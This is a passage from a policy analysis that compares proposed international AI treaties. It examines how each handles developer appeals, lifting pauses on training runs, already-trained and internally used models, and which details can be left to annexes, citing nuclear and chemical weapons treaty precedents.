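No text in the table clearly gives a developer the right to appeal. Governments have slightly more recourse under Miotti's treaty, which sends disputes between members to negotiation or another peaceful method under Article 33 of the UN Charter. That article lists arbitration and courts, so two governments could agree to let a court decide, but neither could force the other to appear.

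The adjudicator in the framework convention would hear disputes between governments and cases from countries without adequate laws of their own, then recommend penalties or remedies to the council. The council would decide on enforcement, and would also have adopted some of the law that the adjudicator applied. A government that had lost a vote in the council could therefore win its case and still need the council to act on it. Even so, an adjudicator's published reasons would make it harder for the council to ignore a mistake.

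Developers would also find it hard to appeal against the results of tests they aren't allowed to see, and GCSP expects some evaluations to be classified. None of the proposals provides for judges or advisers with security clearance who could examine classified evidence on the developer's behalf.

### Ending a halt

MIRI's draft is more precise about ending an attack than about ending a pause. Under Article XII, a country that has attacked a data centre or seized chips must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, the other side verifiably gives up the equipment, or the attacker itself concludes that the threat is over. A run stays paused until the technical body "deems it safe", and the draft does not require that body to give reasons or to review the pause after a set time.

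Miotti's future agency could lift the whole moratorium, but the treaty has no procedure for releasing a single model. The conditional treaty has no provision for restarting a paused model. The institutes would presumably test the model again, but a developer that had fixed the problem could not insist on a retest, and an institute with few staff might have more urgent work.

The framework convention again has the most complete provisions for ending a halt. Its ban on the riskiest AI lasts until safety methods reduce the risk to a tolerable level, and the scientific commission must update its risk assessments as those methods improve. A halt could therefore end through the same process that began it, without a special vote. The commission would still need a deadline, since "ongoing" reassessment could mean every month or every three years.

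### Models that already exist

Many of the proposals concentrate on new training, although a model can still be dangerous after its training ends. MIRI's draft lets owners keep running older models, but its testing article lets the technical body require evaluations only of models that come from declared training within the agreement's limits. This excludes older models that nobody trains further, even though the notes to the same article warn that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better. If the technical body discovered such a method, it would have no clear right to test the most powerful models with it.

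Miotti's ban on possession and use covers these models, as do the framework convention's risk levels. If the commission moved a company's model into the third of four levels, only the joint laboratory could run it, and the company would presumably have to switch off its copies.

Models that a company uses only internally are easier to miss. GCSP sees governments converging on testing before release, which would not cover a model that its developer never released. A company could use such a model to automate its own research, which is the danger in the ninety-day example. PauseAI requires approval for training and for "deployment", but doesn't define deployment. A company with approval to train could argue that letting its own researchers use the finished model was not deployment. The conditional treaty has a similar gap because it pauses "development", and a company might say that development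 had finished. Miotti's ban on "use" closes this gap for models above the compute limit. So does the framework convention, which requires a licence to use models at its second risk level as well as to build them.

### What annexes can settle

Defenders of the drafts can reasonably answer many of these complaints by pointing out that treaties are hard to change, AI moves quickly, and a detail that negotiators fix too early may be wrong by the time it applies. Scher and colleagues deliberately leave much of the detail to annexes and ask readers to treat their numbers as guesses. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settled the details of inspections with the IAEA separately. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) similarly recommends a single framework instrument with annexes that governments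 can negotiate and implement.

The convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues might begin with little more than a conference of its members, leaving most other bodies to later protocols so that governments could agree quickly. They acknowledge that they have not resolved how much assurance of safety to require before development may continue, or who should measure it. Hausenloy and colleagues also say that they do not address the rules needed to enforce their ban.

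Nuclear history supports this defence when it comes to measurement. The 1968 treaty did not fix how often inspectors would visit, how they would account for plutonium, or what standard of proof would apply. The standard came later, in the IAEA's model agreement, which was drawn up after the treaty took effect. Under that agreement, the Board can report a country to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, even without proof that any has.

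But the IAEA's Statute, which governments approved in 1956, had already given the agency's Board the power to make the finding. The negotiators of 1968 could postpone the details because an agency with a working Board existed by then, whereas no such body exists for AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides its rules in much the same way. Its negotiators evidently thought that who decides, and by when, was too important to leave for later, so they settled both in the main text. It requires a three-quarters vote within twelve hours to cancel a challenge inspection, and it gives an accused government ten days to answer a request for clarification. An annex contains the timetable for entering the site.

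By that test, MIRI's draft does better than most of the others, since it names the body that makes the finding and the governments that can veto it. However, Article IV does not set the standard for a finding or expressly leave it for later. A bracketed note in the article provides for an annex on how to monitor training runs, but the next paragraph, on pausing a run with worrisome abilities, has no such note.

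Even supporters of framework conventions want some of this settled at the start. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the later protocols in advance with a timetable for negotiating them, specifying how verification will work, and creating an institution to carry it out. Specialists could then set test methods, compute thresholds and the intervals between tests later, and revise them as AI changes. Rules on testers' shareholdings could probably wait too, as long as they were in place before the first test.

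The standard for finding a model "worrisome" is harder to postpone, because governments bargain differently once they know whose model is at stake. Before any dispute, the United States and China might both accept a strict standard, since either could need protection from the other's model. Suppose instead that the agreement took effect without a standard and an American model failed a test on day 40. American negotiators would want a definition that cleared it and Chinese negotiators would want a stricter one, so they would be deciding that case while negotiating the annex.
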